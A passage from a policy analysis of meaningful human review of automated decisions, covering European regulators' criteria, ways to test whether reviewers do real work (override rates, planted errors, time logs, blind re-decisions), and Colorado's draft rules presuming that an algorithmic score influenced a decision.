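Even a poor review may be better than none. Fraud findings by Michigan's unemployment agency were wrong roughly half as often when a person was involved, though that involvement may not explain the whole difference. If a doctor catches only a quarter of the errors in messages to patients, the patients whose messages are corrected are still better off.

Green replies that this is the wrong comparison. Governments often justify using a doubtful algorithm by promising that a person will oversee it. Without that promise they might not use it, so the reviewer's presence may expose people to errors they would otherwise have avoided. He argues that if officials trust a system only on condition that someone frequently overrules it, they should improve it or stop using it. He makes a similar criticism of the *Loomis* ruling, arguing that if judges may use a risk score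 only when it makes no difference to the sentence, there is no reason to show it to them.

The right comparison depends on what the deployer would do without a reviewer. A British bank may now lawfully refuse most loans by software alone, so for its customers the alternative to a weak review may well be no review. If a police force could get approval for facial recognition only by promising human checks, the alternative is not using it, and Green's reply is persuasive. The reply is less persuasive if the alternative is unaided human judgment that is even worse. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment favoured some applicants by gender and nationality even without an AI.

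Removing people from decisions altogether could also do harm that error rates don't capture. Without human review in Allegheny County, the faulty scores would have determined which children received a visit. *Better Together*, an article on fairness in the EU's AI Act, argues that human oversight also makes somebody accountable and brings empathy into decisions. A person who has lost her benefits may want an official to listen to her, even if software would reach the same result.

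Most of the critics would accept this. Green does not want to leave decisions to software, and would require agencies to justify both the algorithm and the human oversight before using either. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want the law to regulate the person and the software as one system. The critics object to treating a reviewer's presence as a substitute for other protections, and a legislature could keep the reviewer without doing that. Accountability and empathy also require the reviewer to do more than sign off on a decision.

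Defenders of human review also point out, correctly, that critics rarely show that anyone intended to evade the law. Neither the judgment against Uber nor Cigna's internal documents establish such intent, and the one witness in New York who spoke of planned evasion named nobody.

The critics' argument doesn't depend on intent. Wagner and Green are concerned with the incentives the law creates, and an applicant loses the same protection whether her reviewer was a sham from the start or just stopped reading. Chan's lenders avoided the explanations without being told to, which suggests how this can happen without a plan. But a critic who calls the practice evasion is alleging intent, and incentives alone can't support that. Intent also matters when choosing a remedy. A heavy fine may deter an employer from appointing a reviewer for show, but it will not help a conscientious reviewer who has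 400 files to finish by Friday.

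## What makes a review meaningful and how to test it

European regulators treat meaningful review as a set of conditions, because failing to meet one can make the others useless. A reviewer with full authority, good training and good intentions may still approve files she hasn't read if she has 400 to finish by Friday.

Four regulators have set out these conditions in some detail. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and then a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on a draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) in March 2025 and issued the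 final guide that July. Britain's ICO published *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) as a draft and consulted on it until 29 May 2026.

These texts are guidance and do not bind courts. They build on the WP251 guidelines but cover the reviewer's working conditions in much more detail. Such guidance seems needed. In an impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

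### Authority to change the result

The AEPD calls this criterion "competence", meaning that the reviewer's role includes the power to alter the outcome. Its example of someone without that power is a prison officer in a parole case. Software predicts whether the prisoner will reoffend and a judge decides, so the officer can change neither the prediction nor the decision. The ICO wants reviewers to have "discretion and authority to alter the decision", and the EDPS adds that their task description should explicitly include this authority.

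An organisation can easily write a task description without showing the reviewer how to change a decision. In one of the Dutch draft's examples, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to change anything in the system. An inspector would not find this problem by reading the manager's job description, but would find it quickly by asking the manager to reverse a test alert.

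A reviewer can also have the authority to change individual decisions but not to fix the fault behind them. Suppose the loan officer notices that the bank's software treats a blank field as zero income. She can approve the applicant in front of her, but the software will keep recommending refusal for everyone else with the same blank field, and her colleagues may not notice. The EDPS checklist addresses this with "stop-the-line" authority, which lets a reviewer halt the whole system over a suspected general fault without risking reprisals.

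### Competence

Reviewers need to know both the subject and the software. The AEPD stresses subject expertise and says that disputing an automated diagnosis requires a health professional in the relevant specialty. For the ICO, the emphasis is on understanding the software's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks", which it says reviewers should do. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks for both kinds of knowledge but accepts that one person may not have them both, in which case it suggests a team of people who know the subject and colleagues who can assess the algorithm.

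A training certificate proves little more than attendance. An auditor could learn more from the questions listed in the Dutch draft, such as how the output would change if a particular input changed, how often the algorithm makes mistakes, and whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm. The EDPS recommends periodically testing this last ability.

Expertise may not be enough to make a review meaningful. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience, though all the radiologists would presumably have met a competence requirement. The EDPS also cites research which found that direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias, so practice on known failures may help more than general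 instruction.

### Information beyond the score

The regulators' wording differs most on whether reviewers must consider information the system did not use. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says reviewers should be able to weigh facts that the algorithm did not process, including anything the person concerned can tell them. It warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if they cannot. The AEPD likewise wants reviewers to know what context the system left out. The ICO draft only requires them to consider the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based", which a deployer could read as the data the software already had.

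Two regulators' examples show why it matters what information a reviewer considers. In the ICO's example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly arrived late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. In the Dutch regulator's example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker who clocked in later than colleagues, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. An HR manager who looked only at the clock data could catch little more than a clock error. She would correctly confirm that the employee was late without learning why, and her review would still fit the ICO's example.

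To check this criterion, an auditor can sit beside a reviewer and see what appears on the screen, which records she can open, and whether she can contact the person affected by the decision. The order of the information matters too, because people tend to judge later information against whatever they saw first. A reviewer who first sees the label "potential fraudster" may read an innocent file with suspicion. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns that too much data can overwhelm a reviewer, so a deployer can't satisfy this criterion just by putting everything on the screen.

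### Time

The AEPD calculates that a reviewer who must check decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute. No regulator sets a minimum time per case, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is no ideal figure because it depends on the context. The EDPS suggests limiting the workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during oversight work.

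Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a letter to the Dutch tax administration, that time pressure or an unclear system can hinder an employee so much that the decision counts as solely automated after all. On that view, an agency could bring its decisions under Article 22 just by giving the same staff more files.

Before setting a workload, a deployer can find out how long a proper review takes. The Dutch draft suggests going through the process several times with reviewers, using synthetic files if necessary. But even if the average time allowed per file is reasonable, some reviews can still be bad. Suppose a reviewer has 40 files a day, or 12 minutes each. Most take five minutes, but one lacks a payslip, so she needs to phone the applicant, who may not ring back until the next day. If her manager judges her by the number of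 files she closes, she has a reason to accept the software's answer on that file, even though it is the one where her review could have added most.

### Independence from pressure

The AEPD tells deployers to look for pressure from inside or outside the organisation, such as limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, or harm to reviewers who dispute them. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system may also discourage staff from questioning it. The EDPS adds that reviewers need "fitting intentions", a term from research by Sterz and colleagues. A reviewer who thinks her job is to protect the company's profit margin will not protect applicants, even if she has every other advantage.

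Pressure on reviewers is often informal. A footnote in the Dutch draft quotes a study of Poland's job centres, in which an adviser recalled a trainer, who had helped design the software, warning against correcting profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The Polish regulation contained no such warning, so an auditor who read only the rules would have missed it. Confidential interviews, training materials, and pay and disciplinary records are better evidence of such pressure.

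Record-keeping can itself put pressure on reviewers to agree with the software. In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, the ICO expects deployers to log each occasion when a reviewer overrides the software, with the reasons. A deployer that logged only overrides would make disagreeing more work than agreeing, which is what Privacy International criticised in the Home Office's immigration tool. On the same page, the ICO also advises logging reviewers' decisions more generally. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens avoids the imbalance more clearly because it says reviewers should be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it.

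It is harder to say what should happen to a reviewer who gets a case wrong. The Dutch draft says that she should not be punished for a mistake, but also that this does not rule out consequences for incorrect decisions. The combination is awkward, but there are reasons for both positions. A reviewer who expects to be blamed only when she overrules the software will stop overruling it. If nobody ever checks her work, though, she can stop reading the cases.

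### Timing before the decision takes effect

The ICO requires the review to come before the deployer applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system does not count as review, and neither does looking at a case only after a customer complains. The AEPD points out that some decisions take effect too fast for any review, as when software stops someone from boarding a flight.

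Timestamps usually show whether the review came before the decision, but the deployer chooses which event to call the decision. For example, a benefits agency might suspend a claimant's payments as soon as software flags her, and an official might carefully decide her case three weeks later. The review would come before the formal decision, but she would have no payments when her rent was due. The Dutch letter to the tax administration addresses this by looking at effects. It says that significant consequences may follow only after meaningful review, and that the flag must not automatically cause other significant harm. It mentions the danger that a flag in one year leads to more flags in later years.

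The letter also shows how little a large agency may know about its own reviews. The tax administration was using more than 100 tools to select cases for attention. It reported human involvement for over three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and it did not know about the rest. Some of those tools may not need a reviewer because their effects are minor. For the others, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the administration to find out whether the reported human involvement was meaningful.

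### What the override rate leaves out

All six criteria describe the conditions in which reviewers work. A deployer could meet them all and still have reviewers who miss most errors, so it also needs to measure results. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final Dutch guide includes it among the measures to monitor. The earlier draft called it a starting point for further investigation, and simple algebra shows why it can't be more than that.

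Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Her overrides consist of the errors she catches and the correct outputs she spoils:

override rate = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Two hypothetical reviewers each handle 10,000 cases. One is careful and works with an accurate system (*e* = 1%, *d* = 80%, *f* = 0.1%). The other is inattentive and works with a poor one (*e* = 10%, *d* = 4%, *f* = 0.1%).

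| | Careful reviewer, accurate system | Inattentive reviewer, poor system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 80 | 40 |
| Correct outputs she wrongly changes | about 10 | 9 |
| Total overrides | about 90 (0.9%) | 49 (0.5%) |
| Wrong decisions that remain | about 30 | about 970 |

The second process leaves more than thirty times as many people with a wrong decision as the first, even though both reviewers change fewer than 1% of outputs. A manager who saw only those rates might think the reviewers equally diligent. If the inattentive reviewer's system were even worse, and wrong in 20% of cases, she would make 88 overrides, almost exactly as many as the careful reviewer, but more than 1,900 wrong decisions would remain.

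A high override rate doesn't show that review is working either. If the careful reviewer wrongly changed 5% of correct outputs instead of 0.1%, she would override about 575 cases and leave about 515 wrong decisions, five times as many as the software would have made alone. When frequent overrides are justified, the EDPS regards them as a sign that the system is deficient and should not be used.

Real agreement rates are ambiguous in the same way. An external audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about whether the officers were exercising their own judgment. The 5% of cases in which officers departed from VioGén would be far too few if the tool was wrong in 20% of cases, but most of those departures would be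 mistakes if it was wrong in only 1%.

The override rate is more useful for comparisons. If a deployer assigns files at random and one reviewer overrides a tenth as often as her colleagues, the software is unlikely to explain the difference. A sudden fall in the rate after a manager introduces a new target also deserves an explanation. In both cases, someone still has to examine the files.

### Planted errors

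A deployer can measure *d* directly by inserting cases it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls the method "mystery shopping".

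Twenty planted errors would be enough to distinguish the two reviewers in the table. The careful one would catch about sixteen, and the inattentive one probably one or none. The deployer should plant difficult but correct cases too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

With good estimates of *d* and *f*, the deployer can even work backwards from the override rate, *r*, to the system's error rate:

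*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

For the inattentive reviewer, this gives (0.49% − 0.1%) / (4% − 0.1%), or 10%. The estimate will often be rough. Twenty cases are enough to show that *d* is very low, but not whether it is 4% or 8%, and measuring an *f* of 0.1% would take thousands of cases known to be correct.

Planted cases take staff time, since someone has to invent believable files and remove them before they affect anyone. They also test only for mistakes their designer thought of. A misplaced comma in an income figure is easy to plant, but a slight preference for white applicants, like the one in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, is not, because no single file would reveal it. If the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones, the test will overstate how well the reviewer catches mistakes.

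Reviewers may also resent being tested, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly. The EDPS would insert anomalies only where this doesn't harm reviewers' performance or affect individuals. A deployer could reduce these problems by promptly giving reviewers their own results and judging the process by combined results rather than individual scores.

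A related technique needs no fake files. The deployer can mix randomly chosen cases in with those the algorithm selected, so that reviewers cannot assume every file is suspicious. The Dutch officials who checked high-scoring benefit applications might have approached their files differently if some had been chosen at random.

### Time logs

Most case-management software can record when a reviewer opened a file and when she decided, so time logs are easy to collect. Very short times are strong evidence that no review happened, as with the 1.2-second average reported for Cigna's denials.

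Logs of review time are poor evidence that a review happened. A file may stay open for twenty minutes while the reviewer does something else, and an expert may properly settle a simple case in thirty seconds. Logs that also record which documents the reviewer opened are more informative, though she may open a document without reading it. Once a deployer sets a minimum time, reviewers with work to get through will learn to leave files open. The full distribution of review times is therefore more useful than the average. If a simple renewal and a disputed 90-page claim both take forty seconds, the reviewer is probably not adjusting her effort to the case.

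### Deciding a sample again

The most informative test is to have another qualified person decide a random sample of cases from the beginning, without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's answer. If she sees either, she may defer to it, as the first reviewer may have deferred to the software. The EDPS describes a similar arrangement for live decisions, in which two people assess a case at the same time without knowing each other's conclusions.

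The sample has to include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software. The EDPS checklist sensibly provides for analysing every override, but this would find none of the 960 errors that the inattentive reviewer missed, because she agreed with the software in all of them. The checklist also suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, covering both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. The second person needs the case file itself, because a log may record only that someone clicked "approve".

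This takes a lot of time. If a proper decision takes 20 minutes, deciding 10% of 10,000 cases again would take about 333 hours. A smaller sample can reveal a high error rate but can't measure a low one precisely. Among 200 random cases, the inattentive reviewer's process would yield about 19 wrong decisions, while the careful reviewer's would probably yield one or none, too few to tell whether her error rate is 0.3% or 1%.

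Disagreement between the reviewer and the second person does not show who was right, because two conscientious loan officers will sometimes reach different conclusions on the same file. A deployer can allow for this by first measuring how often its staff disagree when none of them has seen a score. If they differ on 10% of files, a 10% difference between the reviewer and the second person is not evidence of rubber-stamping.

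A sample also cannot replace the review it is testing. Under the ICO draft, ad hoc spot-checks do not count as meaningful involvement, because some decisions will never be checked. The EDPS adds that sampling finds mistakes only after they may have done harm. A deployer that finds 19 wrong decisions in a sample of 200 can infer that there are hundreds more in the files it did not sample, but the people affected will hear nothing unless it reopens those files.

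## Presuming that the machine mattered: Colorado's rules

Planted errors and blind second decisions can expose a nominal reviewer, but only someone with access to the deployer's files and staff can use these tests. A rejected applicant has no such access, and a regulator usually gets it only after finding a reason to investigate. Draft rules from Colorado's Attorney General address this problem through the burden of proof. If a decision-maker sees a score and reaches the result it pointed to, the rules would presume that the score influenced the decision. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning the deployer can offer evidence that the score had no influence.

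### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's first law on the subject, SB 24-205 of 2024, covered AI systems that made a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan, or were a "substantial factor" in making it. Under the Act's broad definition, an AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. A bank's scoring system was therefore covered even if a loan officer weighed its scores carefully, because a score could still have altered her decision.

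That law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which replaces it from 1 January 2027. The new Act covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the definition, which has two parts:

- The output is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning that its role is not too small to matter.
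- The output "affects the outcome", including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying.

Under the 2024 wording, the Attorney General could have relied on how a process was designed, since that shows what a score can do. "Affects the outcome" seems to require proof of what happened in the particular case, which is much harder for an outsider to get. The legislature gave him some help by letting him clarify the definition through "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators".

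The new Act also requires less of companies. The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers no longer have a duty of reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The rebuttable presumption in the new draft rules works against the deployer, whereas the one in the 2024 law favoured companies by presuming they had used reasonable care if they took certain steps.

The bank may refuse the loan applicant even when its software's score materially influences the decision, but it must give notice beforehand that it uses such software and explain the software's role within thirty days of refusing her. She can then ask to see and correct her data and, in some circumstances, ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

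### Two standards with the same trigger

The Department of Law, which the Attorney General heads, published its draft rules on 11 August 2026 and asked the public to choose between two versions of the test. The presumption arises in the same way under both. There must be an output such as a score, ranking or recommendation, or one that sets a threshold or narrows the options, and it must meet three conditions:

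- It concerns the individual.
- The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or it screened the data she saw.
- It is consistent with the outcome.

The loan applicant's case meets all three, because the officer saw her score of 540 and the recommendation to refuse, and then refused. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips says the presumption would also apply to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. The firm thinks the description fits most résumé-ranking software.

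The two versions differ on how small an output's role in a decision must be for the decision to fall outside the Act, and on what evidence can show that the role was that small.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is too minor to count if... | its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental | it was not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | That alone does not make the output minor | The output may be minor if the others played a significantly larger role |
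| Evidence that can rebut the presumption | The decision-maker recorded her own judgment before the output was available, never saw the output, decided against it, or applied another documented cut-off consistently; other persuasive evidence of independent judgment also counts | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, the outcome was consistent with it, and she had the authority and subject knowledge to decide |

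The law blog Byte Back (2026) judged that deployers would find it easier to argue under Standard 2 that a tool falls outside the Act. One reason is that Standard 2 allows a decision-maker to see the score before reading the file, even though the score may influence how she reads it. Under Standard 1, the clearest evidence is a judgment recorded before the score could affect it.

In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants read the résumés and still reproduced the AI's moderate bias. An employer whose reviewers did the same could offer most of the evidence Standard 2 calls for. The employer might still lose if the Attorney General could show that the other information hadn't played a significantly larger role, but he would need data from many hiring decisions to show that.

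Standard 2 also stretches the statute's wording, since a factor can be less than substantial without being too small to matter. Its defenders can argue that because the bill separately excluded "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses", "de minimis" must cover more than trivial uses or it would be redundant.

The department chose Standard 2. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) describes the interim draft of 6 October, which put the presumption in Rule 6.1 and the definition of a de minimis factor in Rule 2.2. A deployer could now rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review of substantial information, evidence of hard cut-offs that it applied consistently, or other evidence from the time of the decision. The department took further comments until its hearing on 26 October. The Act requires the Attorney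 General to adopt rules on disclosures by 1 January 2027. The wording and numbering of either draft could change before adoption.

### Whether agreement proves anything

Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the choice of Standard 2 but asked the department to remove the trigger's third condition, that the output be consistent with the outcome. He argued that the condition "conflates correlation with causation", because a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds would still trigger the presumption. He wrote that the rule therefore "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it", and argued that it also gives businesses less reason to employ reviewers.

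He is right that agreement is weak evidence of influence. Suppose the bank's software recommends refusing 300 applicants. A loan officer who reads every file closely and gives the score no weight might agree in 270 cases, while one who signs everything would agree in all 300. The presumption would apply to 90% of the careful officer's cases and 100% of the careless one's, so neither it nor an override rate would do much to distinguish them.

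But the deployer's evidence is meant to distinguish them, so the trigger doesn't have to. The bank knows what its officer opened, when she opened it and what she wrote, while the applicant knows only that it refused her. The presumption makes missing records count against the bank. Otherwise, the Attorney General would have to prove that the officer would have decided differently if she had never seen the score, and the bank might win by keeping no records.

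Wrongly applying the presumption to a careful bank also does less harm than wrongly exempting a careless one. The careful bank has to send some explanations and reconsider some refusals, but the careless bank's applicants lose their rights to both and may never learn that the bank used a score.

Crenshaw argues that the Act requires an output to affect the outcome, and that agreement between the two does not by itself show this. However, the definition lists ranking and scoring among the ways an output can affect an outcome. The department could reasonably infer that a score probably had some effect if the decision-maker saw it and acted in line with it, as long as the deployer gets a fair chance to show otherwise.

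His worry about incentives applies more strongly to Standard 1. Under that standard, the Act might still cover a decision after a conscientious review if the reviewer saw the score first. Under Standard 2, a genuine review is the deployer's main way to take a decision outside the Act.

#### How much the deployer has to prove

The August draft says that evidence "may" rebut the presumption but does not say how convincing the evidence must be. Under Colorado's general rule of evidence for civil cases, a presumption requires the other side to produce some evidence, but the burden of persuading the court stays where it began. If that rule applies, the bank could produce the officer's signed statement that she reviewed the file independently, and the Attorney General would then have to prove that the score mattered.

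The department was more explicit elsewhere in the same draft, where a deployer that claims a human review would not be commercially reasonable "bears the burden" of showing this with specific evidence. Similar wording in the presumption would make it considerably stronger, because a court unsure whether the officer had thought about the case would have to decide against the bank.

### What the other commenters wanted

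Before the department published its draft, the technology industry association CCIA (2026) asked it to raise the threshold. CCIA pointed out that counting any output that is more than de minimis sets a much lower threshold than California's "replace or substantially replace". The comparison is fair, but the Colorado legislature chose the lower threshold. The Attorney General can clarify the statute's words by rule, but he would have difficulty defending a rule that substituted California's.

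At the October hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries warned of possible conflicts with existing laws and said little time was left to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber asked for a grace period, staged deadlines, or at least twelve months to comply after the department publishes the final rules. It also complained that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs. The timing objection is reasonable, since a bank that must change how its officers record decisions will need more than a few days to do it.

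The opposing criticism came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The groups called the proposed rules a positive step but objected to provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". This criticism and the Chamber's claim that the presumption would discourage human review are both advocates' predictions about how companies would use the wording.

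The Chamber asked the department to confirm that tools applying "deterministic, pre-set human criteria", such as eligibility thresholds, are not covered at all, which could open a large gap in the rules. Crenshaw argues that such tools exercise no discretion. But people set the bank's cut-off of 600 in advance too, even though a statistical model produces the score. Cigna's PxDx also worked from a preset list of tests and diagnoses. This exemption could exclude a tool like PxDx without anyone having to ask what the doctors did.

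In one example from the August draft, software finds that a home buyer earns more than a grant programme's limit of $75,000, and an employee reviews the refusal. The draft treats the software as covered and requires the organisation to explain the refusal. This seems inconsistent with the October draft, which accepts a consistently applied cut-off as grounds for rebutting the presumption. Crenshaw asked the department to revise examples that contradict its rebuttal factors.

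### What rejected candidates would learn

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft, applies the Act to several hiring decisions. In one example, Employer A uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. It must explain to the other 77 their rights under the Act. Because the software uses a consumer report, the employer already sends a notice under federal law, and it may add the explanation to that notice. These 77 are in the same position as the people whose 900 applications went unopened in the earlier example, and nothing in this example suggests that the later interviews make the whole process human.

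Employer B uses software to recommend promotions, and two people review each recommendation. The employer must still tell a software developer who is not promoted that an automated system was involved, and give her the main reasons. In a third example, an employer gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores, and tells an unsuccessful candidate that it did. Equal weighting could take a tool outside New York City's law but probably not Colorado's, even under Standard 2, because the interviewers' scores would not have played a significantly larger role.

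These examples illustrate the explanations but do not test the presumption. Employer B might try to rebut the presumption by showing that its two reviewers examined the developer's work independently.

The draft requires the explanation to describe the roles of the software and any human reviewers, which would help a candidate work out whether anyone opened her file. But the sample wording includes phrases like "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision", which could describe an hour's review or only a signature. The draft forbids misleading statements, so an employer that used this phrase when the reviewer had only signed would be taking a risk, though a candidate would have difficulty finding out.

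### The right to a second look

A person who receives an adverse decision that the software materially influenced can ask for "meaningful human review". Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as amended by the Senate on 6 May, defines this as review by a trained person with authority to override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, understand the software's purpose, limits and main factors, and "not default to the system output". Crenshaw told the department that the statute requires "only" a trained person with authority, which leaves out what the definition requires the reviewer to do.

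The August draft added working conditions much like those in the European guidance. Where feasible, the reviewer must not be the person who made the original decision or one of that person's subordinates. Senior managers may not steer her, and the deployer must protect her from retaliation. The deployer must acknowledge the request within 10 days and send the result within 45, with reasons specific to the evidence. It must also record who reviewed the case, when, what evidence she had and why she decided as she did. These provisions were in Rule 7.7. The October draft moved the subject to Rule 8.7, which the Chamber still considered too prescriptive.

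The draft also states that "ADMT may not assist" in the review. This does not rule out all AI tools, because the Act's definition of ADMT excludes those that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. A reviewer could probably use an AI assistant that finds the relevant page in a file, as in the study of default judgments, but she could not use the bank's scoring software to reassess the case.

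The exclusion for summaries also creates a problem at the earlier stage, because a summary can influence a decision without containing a score. If it leaves out the applicant's explanation for a missed payment, the loan officer may refuse her without knowing she gave one, and the bank could argue that no covered technology took part. The draft treats any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, so a summary that called her unreliable would probably count, but one that only left out her explanation probably would not.

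#### A review that only checks the machine

Under the August draft, a meaningful review is one that could change the outcome, and the reviewer should choose the type of review accordingly. In one example, a landlord declines to renew a tenant's lease because the software counted rental violations she had been cleared of. Running the software again would repeat the mistake, so the reviewer must look at the tenant's evidence.

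The draft's example of a store credit card requires much less of the reviewer. The software refuses a shopper, and she asks for a review. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the store's threshold. The draft says this is enough and that the reviewer "does not have to conduct a substantive review of the underlying evidence".

By that reasoning, the bank could answer the loan applicant by confirming that 540 is less than 600. The reviewer would have full authority and might have good training, but she would have used neither. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires her to consider primary evidence and not default to the software's output. The best defence of the example is that the shopper gave no reason to doubt the result. The loan applicant could protect herself by sending new evidence with her request, if she knows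 what would help.

The draft also says that a full reversal indicates that a review was meaningful. It does not say that upholding a decision counts against the reviewer, and it shouldn't, because the original decision may have been right. Even a reversal is doubtful evidence of a meaningful review, because a company could reverse a few low-stakes decisions to make its reviews look serious, and some reversals will be mistakes.

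#### When a review costs too much

The right applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, deployers are to weigh the harm to the person and whether it can be undone against considerations such as the cost of review, the company's size and whether qualified reviewers are available. If the person faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumes that review is reasonable. The company can rebut this by showing that review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

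Housing qualifies in the draft's examples, but an ordinary job application probably would not. If all 900 rejected applicants asked for a 20-minute review, the employer would need 300 hours, which it could argue is too much for five vacancies. But it would have to produce specific evidence, and probably far fewer than 900 would ask.

The review may also come too late. The employer has 30 days to explain a rejection and another 45 to complete a review, so a candidate who replies immediately might still wait 75 days. The draft asks deployers to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible", but by then the employer may have filled all five jobs.

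### Exemptions and enforcement

Colorado's Act covers some organisations that California's rules do not, because it sets no minimum size and applies to non-profits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But several of the cases that made nominal review a public issue might fall outside the Act.

The Senate's May text covers work only where it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. Ride-hailing companies commonly treat their drivers as independent contractors, so a driver whose account Uber closed might have no claim. The bill also excludes activities relating to technologies for "fraud prevention". The exclusion also mentions identity checks and controls required by law, so a court might read it narrowly. If a court read it broadly, a company could use a system that suspends people for suspected fraud without being subject to the Act, whether or not a person reviewed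 the suspensions.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, under consumer protection law. It gives individuals no new right to sue, although they can still bring discrimination claims under existing law. Before acting, the Attorney General must give a company 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected. According to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), this requirement lasts until 1 January 2030 and does not apply to knowing or repeated violations. A bank caught for the first time relying on a nominal reviewer might therefore avoid a penalty by sending the missing explanations and offering proper reviews.

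Crenshaw reports that the department said, in the letter accompanying the October draft, that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it gives low priority to human review that has gradually deteriorated, because nobody intended the deterioration.

An April 2026 lawsuit by the AI company xAI over the 2024 Act adds some uncertainty. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended. The legislature replaced the challenged provisions a month after xAI sued, so the company's arguments may not carry over to the new Act. In any case, the new duties do not begin until January 2027.

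### How a determined deployer's paperwork would fare

Suppose the bank wants its score to decide every loan but also to stay outside the Act. Under Standard 2, it could give its loan officer written authority to depart from the score, send her on a course and display the whole application on her screen. For each refusal she would tick a box saying, "I independently reviewed the file and reached my own conclusion." Almost any file contains something that would support a refusal, such as a recent change of job, so the outcome would nearly always be consistent with the other information.

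The bank could then document all four points in the August version of Standard 2 without anyone having thought about an applicant. Only the claim of independent review would be false, so the case would depend on what else the records showed. The officer's ticked boxes would be worthless if she decided 50 files in ten seconds, as a former Cigna doctor described, but much harder to disprove if she kept each file open for two minutes and scrolled to the end.

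Standard 1 would make the scheme harder for the bank but would not stop it. The bank could require the officer to record a view before the score appeared, and tell her to enter "refuse" every time. Suppose the software then recommended refusing 60 of 200 applicants and approving 140. All 60 refusals would match a judgment recorded in advance, and the bank could offer these records to rebut the presumption. An investigator who examined only the refusals would find nothing wrong. The other 140 files would expose the scheme, because in every one the officer would have switched from "refuse" to "approve" after seeing the score.

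An honest version of the same record would measure the score's influence more directly than any other evidence in either draft. If the officer's first view differed from the recommendation in 50 of 200 cases, and she switched to the recommendation in 45 of them, the bank would know that the score had probably changed 45 decisions, and it could show that she had reached the other 155 results herself. To collect this evidence, the bank would have to do little more than hide the score until the officer had typed her answer.

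Either kind of paperwork matters only if the Attorney General asks for it. As in New York City, the deployer is the first to judge its own case, so if the bank concludes that it can rebut the presumption, it sends the applicant no explanation under the Act.

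## Duties on the review and on the institution

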